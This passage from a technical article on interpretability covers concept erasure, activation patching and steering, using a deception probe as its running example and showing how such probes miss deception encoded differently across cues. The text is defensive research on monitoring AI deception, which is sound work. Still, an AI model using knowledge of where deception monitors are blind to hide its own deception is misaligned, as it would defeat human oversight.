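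The small Mamba's average of 0.464 includes one unusual training run out of four. In that run, INLP stopped after 23 directions and a new probe scored 0.514, close to chance, yet the model still solved the parity task as well as before. No other completed erasure in the grid of small networks left performance intact. The erasure was at the last of the model's four layers, so no later layer could have recomputed the answer. Parity most likely survived in some nonlinear form.

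The larger models have the opposite problem, because INLP often failed to finish. Probe accuracy fell to chance within the limit of 256 removed directions in only 4 of 16 combinations of model, task and training run. A 768-dimensional layer apparently holds many more copies of the target than a 128-dimensional one. Jiang treats the measured losses as lower bounds on the loss from complete erasure. The measured losses also vary widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity, so they don't support a precise estimate for either model.

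### Choosing what to delete, and where

A probe's direction can be a poor target for deletion even if the probe is accurate. Many people who build probes first rescale each coordinate to have the same variance, and converting the weights back to the original scale increases those on coordinates that barely vary. In the fine-tuned Mamba, the parity direction obtained this way carried no more variation than a random direction. Deleting it reduced accuracy by only 0.02%, but it also removed hardly any variation, so the result doesn't show whether the model uses parity.

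The layer where a probe works best may also be the wrong place to intervene. On the bracket task, the probe for Pythia 160M was most accurate at layer 11, while deleting its direction did most damage at layer 7, where it cost 30.2 percentage points. For Mamba 130M the corresponding layers were 23 and 19. Deletion at layer 23, where the probe was 99.0% accurate, cost only 0.67 points. A researcher who ablated only the best probe layer would have missed nearly all of the effect. (These were single-direction deletions, so even the large drops show fragility at that layer and not that the model needs the concept there.)

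### When the class means coincide

INLP often needs dozens of rounds because each round removes the directions that its classifier used. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every class, so an eraser needs to remove just the differences between those averages.

To prove one direction, let a linear probe give each activation h the score w · h + b. If inputs with and without the concept have the same average activation, their average scores are also the same. For a convex loss such as that of logistic regression, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the average score, by Jensen's inequality. The probe therefore does no better than a constant guess that gives every input that average score. In the other direction, if the means differ, a small weight along the difference between them lowers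 the loss below that of the best constant guess.

"Beat" here refers to loss. A linear score can have an AUROC other than 0.5 even when its average is the same for both classes, for example if one class is much more skewed than the other. But a probe that minimizes logistic loss gives every input the same score on such data, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

For two classes, the theorem gives a simple way to erase a concept, called mean projection. Let δ be the difference between the class means, scaled to length 1. Replacing each h with h′ = h − (h · δ)δ makes the class means equal, so no linear probe can improve on a constant guess. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared mean projection with 35 rounds of INLP on gender in word vectors. One mean projection gave similar protection and disturbed the similarities between other words much less. However, a few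 extreme examples can shift a mean and spoil the direction.

The theorem also explains why Jiang's deletions failed. He deleted the directions of logistic-regression probes, which generally differ from the difference of means because logistic regression also accounts for how much the activations vary along each direction. After deleting such a direction w, the means still differ by δ − (δ · w)w, which is zero only if w and δ are parallel. In the example with two copies, the difference of means points along (1, 1), and deleting that direction removes both copies. Deleting a single direction can therefore work for a two-class concept if the builder chooses the right one.

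LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), the method that gives the paper its name, achieves the same guarantee while changing the activations as little as possible. If Σ is the covariance of the activations and μ their overall average, then for two classes its formula reduces to

h′ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

The fraction measures the concept along Σ⁻¹δ, the direction of the best least-squares linear readout. LEACE then subtracts that amount along δ, the difference of means. Using h − μ instead of h in the fraction leaves the average activation unchanged. Ordinary deletion sets the projection to zero, which may be far from any value the later layers normally receive.

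None of these methods removes a nonlinear encoding. In the small text classifier that encoded food and country along one direction, the two country classes had nearly the same average, so by the theorem country was almost erased before any deletion. A small neural network could still read it.

### An eraser's guarantee covers only its own inputs

The class means in the theorem come from the data used to fit the eraser. An eraser fitted on stories equalises the means for stories, but may leave the two groups of role-play activations as far apart as before.

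The toy model with matched format shows how little may change. The cue-A direction is (1, 2, 0, 0)/√5. Deleting it takes away the entire difference of means on cue A, so a refitted probe there scores 0.5. On cue B the difference was (1, 0, 2, 0), and the deletion leaves

(1, 0, 2, 0) − ⅕(1, 2, 0, 0) = (0.8, −0.4, 2, 0).

This has length 2.19, down from 2.24. A probe refitted on cue B therefore falls only from 0.943 to Φ(2.19/√2) = 0.939. Someone who ran the refit check on cue A alone would report complete erasure.

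If noise is equal in every direction, removing the probe's direction multiplies the separation on the target inputs by √(1 − α²), where α is the cosine between the two differences of means. When α is 0.2, the separation falls by 2%. In the version with a strong shared feature, where α is 0.8, the probe refitted on cue B would still score 0.829. A probe can therefore transfer well even when most of the signal survives deletion.

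Pooling the two cues doesn't solve this. The difference of means for an equal mixture is (1, 1, 1, 0), and deleting its direction makes the pooled means equal. But the positives still differ from the negatives by (0, 1, −1, 0) within cue A and by (0, −1, 1, 0) within cue B. These differences cancel in the mixture, so no linear probe trained on it can beat a constant guess, but a probe trained on either cue alone has an AUROC of 0.841. To reduce linear probes to chance on both cues, the builder has to delete the difference of means for each cue, which takes two directions.

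Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned in 2020 that gender might be undetectable across a whole collection of professional biographies but still detectable among nurses. To address this, they trained each round's classifier on biographies from a single randomly chosen profession.

Unequal class proportions create a further problem, as He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove. They study image representations that a hospital might want to share for one diagnosis without revealing another medical fact, but the algebra applies to cues as well. Let q be the share of inputs with cue B, and let ρ_A and ρ_B be the shares of inputs in each cue that contain the concept. Let μ_A and μ_B be the average activations for the two cues, and c_A and c_B the covariances between activation and concept within each cue. After perfect linear erasure on the mixture,

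(1 − q)c_A + q c_B = −q(1 − q)(ρ_B − ρ_A)(μ_B − μ_A).

If deception is more common in the role-play examples than in the stories, and the activations still distinguish role-play from stories, the right-hand side isn't zero. At least one of the covariances on the left must then also be nonzero, so a linear probe can still read deception within that cue. Making the concept equally common in every cue removes the term on the right, but the covariances on the left can still cancel each other, as in the toy example.

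He et al. tested LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities. When they split the images by one attribute, classifiers could still detect the other within the groups after erasure. This was true for all four image models tested. The classifiers included small neural networks, so some of the information they detected may have been nonlinear. The paper's alternative to LEACE equalises the means within each group, which follows the same logic as deleting two directions in the toy model.

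The guarantee is only approximate even for new examples of the same kind. He and colleagues show that, once the variances are equalised, the squared difference remaining between the means grows in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of fitting examples. An eraser fitted on a few hundred examples in a 4,096-dimensional layer can therefore leave a noticeable signal. Refitting a probe on the data used to fit the eraser is useless as a check, because LEACE guarantees the result in advance.

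### What deletion does to a language model

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to delete grammatical information from the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. For example, a probe could identify where a phrase began with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for guessing, but deleting this information only changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across six properties, how accurately a probe could identify a property had almost no relation to how much deleting that property reduced word-prediction accuracy.

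For other properties the damage was large. Deleting dependency labels, which describe each word's grammatical role, reduced accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1%. But INLP had to delete 738 directions from BERT's activations, which have only 768 dimensions. Deleting 738 random directions reduced accuracy to 12.3%, so most of the drop would have happened whatever the directions encoded. Barez and colleagues note that amnesic probing assumes the erasure procedure removes the target information and little else, and INLP fell far short of that here.

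Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments with INLP and the two newer methods. Each cell gives BERT's accuracy in per cent after deleting the named information, then after deleting the same number of random directions. The starting accuracy was 94.1%. (It was so high because BERT could see the words that it had to predict.)

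| Information deleted | INLP, 2020 | INLP, 2025 | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 7.1 / 12.3 | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 12.3 / 56.5 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Broad parts of speech | 61.9 / 89.7 | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

In the new INLP runs, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for two of the three properties, so those runs give no evidence that BERT uses either. With mean projection and LEACE, which deleted between 12 and 45 directions, random deletion had little effect, while targeted deletion still had a clear effect. BERT uses dependency labels, but deleting them with LEACE lowers performance by about 7 points, compared with 87 in the original experiment.

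New probes confirmed that the smaller deletions had worked. After LEACE, a probe for dependency labels was 14.3% accurate, compared with about 75% before the deletion and 11.4% for guessing the most common label. The team also gave BERT the correct labels back as extra inputs and retrained its output layer. Accuracy returned to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87.1% after INLP had removed the dependency labels, so INLP must have destroyed other useful information too. Elazar and colleagues found that an undamaged BERT also gains 3 to 4 points from the extra labels and retraining, so the 97% doesn't mean that the repaired model was better than the original.

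The choice of erasure method can change which layer seems to matter most. *LEACE* reports that deleting part-of-speech information with INLP did the most damage at layer 6 of BERT, while deleting it with LEACE did the most damage at layer 11. INLP had removed 360 dimensions and LEACE 17, so the LEACE result is easier to attribute to parts of speech.

### When later layers rebuild the signal

After a concept is deleted at one layer, a later layer may compute it again from the information that remains. For example, a model that has lost the explicit label "noun" can still infer that "table" is usually one. Elazar and colleagues deleted broad parts of speech at one BERT layer at a time and trained new probes on the layers after it. These probes lost only 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points of accuracy when the deletion was in one of the first seven layers, but 16.6 to 46.4 points when it was in one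 of the remaining layers.

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, observed the same kind of recovery in Pythia 70M, a six-layer model that can recite passages such as the standard MIT software licence. They trained a probe to separate memorised passages from paraphrases and tested it on a passage left out of the probe's training data. For comparison, they measured how well a probe could separate two sets of paraphrases, neither of which the model had memorised. Subtracting the second accuracy from the first gives a "gap" specific to memorisation.

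Deleting the probe's direction after layer 4 reduced the gap there from 0.643 to 0.161, but the gap had partly recovered by layer 6. The model continued to recite the passages, and its log-probability for the memorised text fell by at most 0.116 nats per token. Rupa and Andy conclude that the direction the probe reads is separate from the mechanism for reciting. The experiment shows that recitation doesn't depend much on that one direction at that layer. Recitation may still depend on the information the direction carried, because some of that information survived the deletion and later layers rebuilt more of it.

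Keeping a concept out of a model requires erasing it again at every layer. *LEACE* fits an eraser at the first layer, runs the erased activations through the next layer, fits a new eraser on the result, and continues this way to the last layer. Fitting all the erasers on the original model wouldn't be enough, because each deletion changes the activations that later layers produce. Removing parts of speech from LLaMA 7B this way raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random deletions left it at 0.69. For Pythia 6.9B, the loss rose from 0.64 to 3.57. A model that predicted from token frequencies alone would have a loss of 2.66. Pythia's higher loss suggests that repeated deletion damaged more than its handling of grammar, even though random deletions did almost no harm.

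A model's behaviour can also recover without any layer recomputing the concept. Researchers have often seen other components appear to compensate when they delete one, an effect they call self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied it in four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for over half of the effect on the answer. The team varied the signal in these neurons gradually, with λ = 1 for its normal strength, 0 for no signal and −1 for the value that belongs to the opposite answer. The contribution of a later component r to the correct answer followed a straight line,

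E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ,

where own_r is the part that doesn't depend on the deleted signal and γ_r is how strongly the component responds to that signal. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, which means that the component pushes against the signal in the intact model. Deleting the signal reduces that opposition, and this looks like a repair although nothing new has switched on. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) likewise describes corrections between layers that occur during ordinary processing, on nearly all tokens.

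A small change in behaviour after ablation can therefore understate how much the deleted signal contributed. Probes trained on the later layers can detect a rebuilt signal, but they won't necessarily show that a component has stopped opposing one.

### Safety probes that fail ablation

Good detection scores don't predict whether deleting a probe's direction will change the model's behaviour. In a check of 22 cases, covering refusal and sycophancy in four model families, deletion had the expected effect in 17 and failed in the other 5. In Llama 3, deleting the difference of means reduced sycophancy but deleting the logistic-regression direction had no clear effect, although both directions detected sycophancy with an AUROC of at least 0.91. The equal-means theorem may explain this, since only deleting the difference of means is sure to remove all the linear information from the fitting data.

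The five failures should make a builder doubt that the probe reads what drives the behaviour. But they don't show that the model doesn't use the concept at that layer. The model may have used another copy of the signal, or later layers may have rebuilt it. A refit check would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

### A protocol for finding missed features

Ablation can help find a missed feature if the researcher repeats the measurements on each kind of input. For example, a researcher with a deception probe built from stories could repeat them on labelled examples of role-play and exam answers.

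1. Train a ceiling probe on each kind of input and measure how often the model deceives on each. These are the baselines.
2. Fit an eraser on the stories, using mean projection or LEACE, and apply it at the chosen layer to all inputs.
3. Refit a probe separately on stories, role-play and exam answers, and test it on examples that neither the eraser nor the probe has seen. A score near 0.5 on stories confirms the deletion there. A score near the old ceiling on role-play means that the story-built direction missed most of what a linear probe can read in role-play.
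4. Run the model with the deletion in place and measure its behaviour on each kind of input again. Also refit probes on later layers to find out whether the signal returns.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with random deletions of the same number of directions, and preferably of similar variance.

A refitted score far below 0.5 also means the signal survived, because reversing the probe's answers would recover it. Rupa and Andy trained a model so that the probe's direction no longer separated the memorised passages from the paraphrases. A new probe then misclassified every unseen passage (accuracy 0.000).

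The table shows how to interpret the results for role-play. "Falls" means that deception decreases clearly more than it does under the random control.

| Refitted probe on role-play | Deception in role-play | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Near the old ceiling | Unchanged | The probe missed a signal, and the model may be using it |
| Near the old ceiling | Falls | The model used the deleted direction, but another signal remains |
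| Near chance | Falls | The model probably needed the linear information at this layer |
| Near chance | Unchanged | The model doesn't need it here in linear form, or later layers rebuild it |

In the first two rows, the refitted probe gives the next direction to test. In the toy model it points along (0.8, −0.4, 2, 0), which is mostly b, the feature that the cue-A probe missed. The researcher can delete this direction too and measure role-play again. If deception falls only after the second deletion, and random deletions don't lower it, the model was probably relying on something that the story-built probe had missed. But the second probe may have learned a confound in the role-play examples, so it needs the same crossed tests as the first.

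## Activation patching between inputs

Activation patching replaces part of an activation with values the model computed on another input, instead of deleting that part. A researcher runs the model on one input, saves an activation, copies it into a run on another input, and observes how the output changes. To test a deception probe built from stories, the researcher can copy from one role-play run into another only the part of the activation that the probe measures, then only the rest, and compare the effects.

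### One patch, step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use a model's knowledge of landmarks as an example.

1. Run the model on a clean input, such as "The Colosseum is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a contrasting input, such as "The Louvre is in", and record the output.
3. Run the contrasting input again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one from the same layer and position.
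4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Paris" towards "Rome".

The usual measure is a logit difference. Logits are the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities, and here the difference is the logit of "Rome" minus that of "Paris". The recovered fraction puts the result on a common scale:

recovered fraction = (patched − contrast) / (clean − contrast).

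Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the contrasting run and 2 after the patch. The recovered fraction is then 6/8, or 0.75. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the fraction can be above 1 or below 0, because a patch may overshoot or push the output the wrong way.

A patch can also produce a recovered fraction of 0.5 without transferring anything useful, if it garbles the activation so badly that the model favours neither city and the logit difference is 0. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking each answer's logit separately. They trust logit differences more than probabilities, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the metric or the way of corrupting the input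 can affect which components appear to matter.

The pair of inputs determines what patching can find. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre traces the landmark, while replacing the English sentence with "Il Colosseo è dentro" traces the language. Copying activations doesn't change the features that both inputs share, so patching can't show their effects. A deception feature that only role-play activates can't show up in patches between two stories, just as it drops out of a difference of means, so the researcher needs a pair for every cue.

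### Two routes to the same output

Copying an activation from a working run into a failing one tests whether that activation is enough to restore the output. The reverse, copying from a failing run into a working one, tests whether the original activation is necessary for the output. Heimersheim and Nanda call these procedures denoising and noising, and warn that their results can be very different.

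Suppose components A and B both carry a concept to the output, and both are active in the working run and inactive in the failing run.

| Patch | If either route suffices | If the model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Working A into the failing run | Output restored | Output still fails |
| Failing A into the working run | Output still works | Output fails |
| Working A and B into the failing run | Output restored | Output restored |

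A model may carry a concept through two components, A and B. If either one is enough to produce the output, disabling A alone changes nothing because B still carries the concept, but restoring A when both are disabled recovers the output. If the model needs both, disabling A breaks the output, and restoring A has no effect while B is disabled. Disabling components one at a time therefore misses redundant routes, while restoring them one at a time misses routes that depend on each other.

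The patch of both components measures how they interact. Score the output as 1 if it works and 0 if it fails, and compute

interaction = (both restored) − (A restored) − (B restored) + (neither restored).

This gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 if either route suffices, 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 if both are necessary, and 0 if the two contributions add up. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, explain why patching one component at a time generally can't detect such interactions. In 171 of 185 runs on three models, the interaction they looked for was over ten times more visible (in mean square) when they patched both components together. In a direct test of one pair of attention heads, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, so an effect measured alone sometimes still holds when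 another component changes.

Real networks rarely give results as clear as the table's. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes patching activations between a model before and after reinforcement learning, on math contest problems. Copying an eight-dimensional subspace from the original model into the trained one removed 75% of the accuracy gained in training, while copying it the other way produced 50% of the gain. With random subspaces, the figures were −3% and 10%, respectively. The first of the eight directions was an average difference between activations, much like a difference-of-means probe. Copying that direction alone from the original model removed only 22% of the gain, so a probe restricted to it would have missed most of the subspace's effect on accuracy.

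### Backup heads

The best-known case of redundant routes is in GPT-2 small, an early language model. It completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues explained most of this behaviour with 26 attention heads, the units that make up an attention module. Three of them, the "name movers", attend to Mary's name and copy it to the output.

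To check whether they had missed any copies, the team knocked out all three name movers by replacing their outputs with averages from sentences about unrelated people. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over. The team named the eight most influential of these backup name movers. Before the knockout, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers. The others had behaved differently; one, for example, mostly attended to the first mention of John and copied that. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 learned this redundancy because its training randomly switched off parts of the network.

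Comparing the circuit with the model's ordinary behaviour would not have revealed the backup heads. A simpler circuit that left out these and a few other heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, while the circuit that included them was 0.46 away. The team therefore proposed a stricter test, in which the circuit and the model must still agree after the same heads are removed from both. Their own circuit failed this test because a search found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart, so even the fuller circuit was incomplete.

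Heimersheim and Nanda treat backup heads as a case where either the main head or its backup is enough to produce the output. They add that backups usually compensate only partly for losing the main head, and cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of the loss. A probe can similarly miss a feature that affects the output only after the feature the probe reads is removed. Finding such a feature doesn't show that the model uses it in ordinary runs.

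### The probe's component and everything else

To apply patching to a probe, let w be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. Let h₁ be the activation from a run in which the model deceives and h₀ the activation from a matched run in which it is honest. The amount to copy along w is t = w · (h₁ − h₀). Two patches into the honest run split the difference between the activations:

- probe's component only: h₀ + t w
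- everything except the probe's component: h₁ − t w.

If the second patch moves the output towards deception more than the first, the model is using something that the probe has missed.

The toy model with coordinates (g, a, b, s) can show this if we add an output, the deception score y = g + a + b. All the numbers here are invented. A deceptive story has the activation (1, 2, 0, 0), a deceptive role-play has (1, 0, 2, 0), and honest runs have (0, 0, 0, 0), so y is 3 for both deceptive runs and 0 for honest runs. The probe built from stories has the direction (1, 2, 0, 0)/√5. The table gives the recovered fractions for patches into an honest role-play.

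| Copied from | Probe's component only | Everything except it | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive story | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Deceptive role-play | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

In the lower row, t is 1/√5, so the probe's component is (0.2, 0.4, 0, 0), which gives y = 0.6 and a recovered fraction of 0.2. The rest is (0.8, −0.4, 2, 0), which gives y = 2.4 and a recovered fraction of 0.8, so the probe has missed most of what makes this model deceive in role-play.

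Patching from a story does not reveal this, because it transfers the whole effect into role-play. The later layers respond to a and g regardless of the cue. Someone who built a probe and copied activations only from stories would conclude that the probe had missed no features.

Patching between different cues is also difficult in a real model because stories and role-play differ in vocabulary, layout and much else, and patching everything except the probe's component copies all these differences. The researcher should repeat the patch from an honest story and count only the additional effect of the deceptive one. Patching between two role-play scenes that differ only in whether the model deceives avoids most of the problem.

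The two fractions needn't add up to 1. If each patch alone restores the output, either part is enough, and the probe has found one of them. If neither patch restores it but patching the whole activation does, the model needs both parts.

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the learned subspace missed little. The patches copied a concept that the model had picked up from worked examples in its prompt. Copying the whole activation recovered 98.1% of the accuracy gap, while copying only the 4,023 dimensions outside the concept subspace recovered 0.0%. Copying the subspace alone restored the behaviour, so the model didn't need both parts.

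In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) patched a probe's component in multiple-choice questions. The probe uses the activation at the line break after each option to predict whether that option is correct. In one set of contrasting inputs, the correct answer had a different letter. They first patched between options that had the same letter but were correct in only one of the two runs. In Llama 3.2 3B, patching the probe's component recovered 0.870 and patching the whole activation recovered 0.937, so the component accounted for most of the effect at that position. In Qwen3 8B the figures were 0.450 and 0.717, so a feature the probe missed could account for more of the effect.

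When the team copied activations between options with the same text, Llama's figures were −0.01 for the probe's component and 1.02 for the whole activation. This gap isn't evidence that the probe missed a feature. The option was correct in both runs, so the component found by a correctness probe had almost nothing to transfer, and the whole activation presumably carried the option's letter. An effect outside the probe's direction is evidence of a missed feature only if the runs differ in the probe's concept and in little else.

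### Success through a dormant pathway

In the toy example, two thirds of the effect of patching the probe's component in role-play came from the coordinate *a*, which role-play never activates. The patch changed *a* only because the probe's direction combines it with *g*. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a patch can succeed entirely through such a dormant pathway.

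Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x to its output. Its hidden layer has the activation (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and its output is y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃. The signal travels through h₃. The unit h₁ is disconnected because its output weight is zero, and h₂ is dormant because it would affect the output but is always zero.

Next, we patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that leaves h₃, the unit that normally carries the signal, unchanged. Copying from an input of 5 into an input of 1 turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, exactly as it would be for an input of 5. The patch works because the inputs differ in h₁, and patching that difference along this direction also switches on h₂.

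Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on sentences about Mary and John. They wanted a direction for the order of the two names, which the name movers use to exclude one of the names. They used distributed alignment search, which looks for the direction whose patch best changes the output as intended. The table shows the percentage of the logit difference that each patch removed. The aim is to exceed 100%, where the model on average favours the wrong name.

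| What they copied | MLP at layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction eliminated most of its effect, and copying the MLP's whole activation slightly helped the model give the right answer. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything that follows, so for the first check the team removed the part of the direction that the name movers can't read. All updates at a token position pass through the residual stream, so a signal from an earlier component can't bypass a patch there the way it can bypass a patch to an MLP.

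A dormant pathway can make a probe seem to miss less than it does. In the toy example, *a* adds 0.4/3, or 0.13, to the probe's recovered fraction of 0.2 and subtracts the same amount from the remainder. Without it, the split would be 0.07 to 0.93. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) works through a two-dimensional case in which the effect is 1.207 for an optimised direction, 1 for the whole activation and −0.207 for the remainder. The remainder's effect is negative only because it moves back a coordinate that the input never changed, not because the remainder opposes the concept. A small or negative remainder is therefore weak evidence that the probe missed nothing.

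### The reply, and controls that help

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend distributed alignment search, which several of them had developed. They mainly argue that the check for a disconnected part also rejects good directions. In the small network, h₃ is the right direction, with coordinates (0, 0, 1). But part of it, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output, since 2·(−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching along the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect. Activations ordinarily vary along directions that the next layer ignores, so Wu and colleagues see these cases as facts about the network's geometry and reject the word "illusion".

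Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. They count the MLP patch as a failure to find any structure, because it made GPT-2 choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction using a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that a direction found this way would probably not work for other facts.

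The reply is right that a direction isn't necessarily spurious just because it loses its effect when its disconnected part is removed. Its explanation of the −8% from patching the whole activation is weaker. The whole activation includes everything the direction carries, so the 46.7% from patching the direction alone can't be what that layer contributes on ordinary sentences. Makelov and colleagues concede that the layer might contain two real signals that cancel out, but they think this is unlikely, partly because they found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

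The most useful control for a probe is to copy the whole activation first, because a component that has an effect only when copied in part is suspect. But the misleading direction in the small network would pass this control, because copying the whole hidden layer also gives 5. Researchers should patch in the residual stream where possible and use examples that weren't used to choose the direction.

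Choosing a subspace without looking at the output also helps. *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) ranked directions only by how much the activations varied along them. For all but one pair of datasets, the top 64 of 192 directions transferred 85–95% of the achievable effect. Random sets of 64 transferred 6–35%, and the 64 directions with the least variation transferred at most 2%. An ordinary probe has some of this protection because it is trained to separate activations, not to change the output. The toy model shows that the protection is incomplete when the probe's cue differs from the one under test.

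The donor run needs a control as well. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compares each patch with a patch from a prompt that follows the same rule but uses different tokens, and with a patch of the same number of randomly chosen heads.

### Why steering is weaker evidence

Steering adds a multiple of a direction w to the activations during a run, h′ = h + αw. The researcher chooses α and can keep raising it until the behaviour changes. Patching a probe's component also adds a multiple of w, but another run determines the amount.

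Successful steering shows that later layers can respond to a direction, but not that any input activates it. In the small network, adding 2 to h₂ raises the output by 4, although h₂ is zero for every input. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, cites a proof that steered activations fall outside the set of states that prompts can produce. Patching one direction can also create an unnatural combination, such as (3, 2, 1) in the small network. But a researcher can compare that patch with a patch of the whole activation, and steering has no equivalent check.

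Failed steering is hard to interpret too. Liu studied medical questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. Liu then tried 29 ways of steering the model towards correct answers on 1,273 questions, and none had a clear effect. Across questions, the probe's confidence was almost uncorrelated with the effect of steering (−0.002). Yet erasing the concept with LEACE lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while random erasures did not lower it, so the model depended on something in that direction. The probe was weak, and steering might work better along a direction that separates the classes clearly.

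### Four kinds of evidence that come apart

A component can pass several tests on one kind of prompt and still fail on another. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) asked four questions about attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

- Does removing the head damage the task?
- Can a probe read the task from the head's activation?
- After the head's removal, does restoring its own activation in the same prompt repair the damage?
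- Does the activation carry the requested operation into a different prompt?

The tasks included arithmetic, comparisons and calculations with clock times. In Qwen2.5 7B, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers by 1.875 on the time problems and by at most 0.486 on any other kind of task. A probe could identify the kind of task from these heads. Restoring the leading head's activations on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. By the usual standards, that head seems to represent the requested operation.

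Quirke then copied its activation from an addition problem into a matching subtraction problem. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but the corresponding rise was 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. The patch had moved something general about the prompt, with no sign that it had moved addition in particular.

In a table of representative results, eight heads or sets of heads repaired most of the damage within their own prompts, but none transferred its operation cleanly. One head in Llama 3 8B repaired 100% of the damage on questions about digits but moved the score of the other prompt's answer by only 0.001.

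The heads may still carry an operation despite these failures. The prompt still contains the instruction to subtract, and all the other heads still process it. If several components must carry the same operation to change the output, copying one of them will do nothing, as in the case where both routes are necessary. One of Quirke's positive controls fits this explanation. Adding a vector for a comparison task raised Qwen's success from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open, but success stayed at 0.00 when the prompt specified the opposite task. Quirke ran the full set of transfer controls on only about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations, and did not test MLPs or residual-stream directions in the main comparison.

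A deception probe could be in the same position as Qwen's time-arithmetic head. Its direction might pass every test within stories and still not transfer deception when patched into a role-play run.

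## Concepts encoded in several directions, as with truthfulness and refusal

Even after a builder has ruled out confounds, a probe can fail on new inputs because the model encodes the concept for those inputs in directions that the source inputs didn't expose. Truthfulness is the best-studied example. Some researchers think language models have a general truth direction, which a probe can miss if its training data is too narrow. Others think each kind of task has its own direction.

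### One direction per task

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue that truthfulness is encoded in separate directions for different tasks. They had Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and maths, and used a language model to judge whether each answer was correct. They then trained one logistic-regression probe per dataset to predict correctness from the activation at the end of the answer.

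The probes transferred well among three sets of factual questions but poorly to or from biology and maths. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The team then retrained the probes with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. This hardly affected their scores, but most pairs now shared less than 15% of their remaining coordinates.

Finally, the team tried to rebuild each task's direction from the directions θᵢ of the other six,

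θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α₆θ₆,

choosing the weights αᵢ on labelled examples of the target task. The rebuilt probe did worse than an ordinary probe trained on the same task. A probe trained on the other six tasks together also fell well short, and a system of 16 small neural networks did no better. Azizian and colleagues conclude that models probably have several geometries of truth, which are "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent".

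### Five kinds of truth

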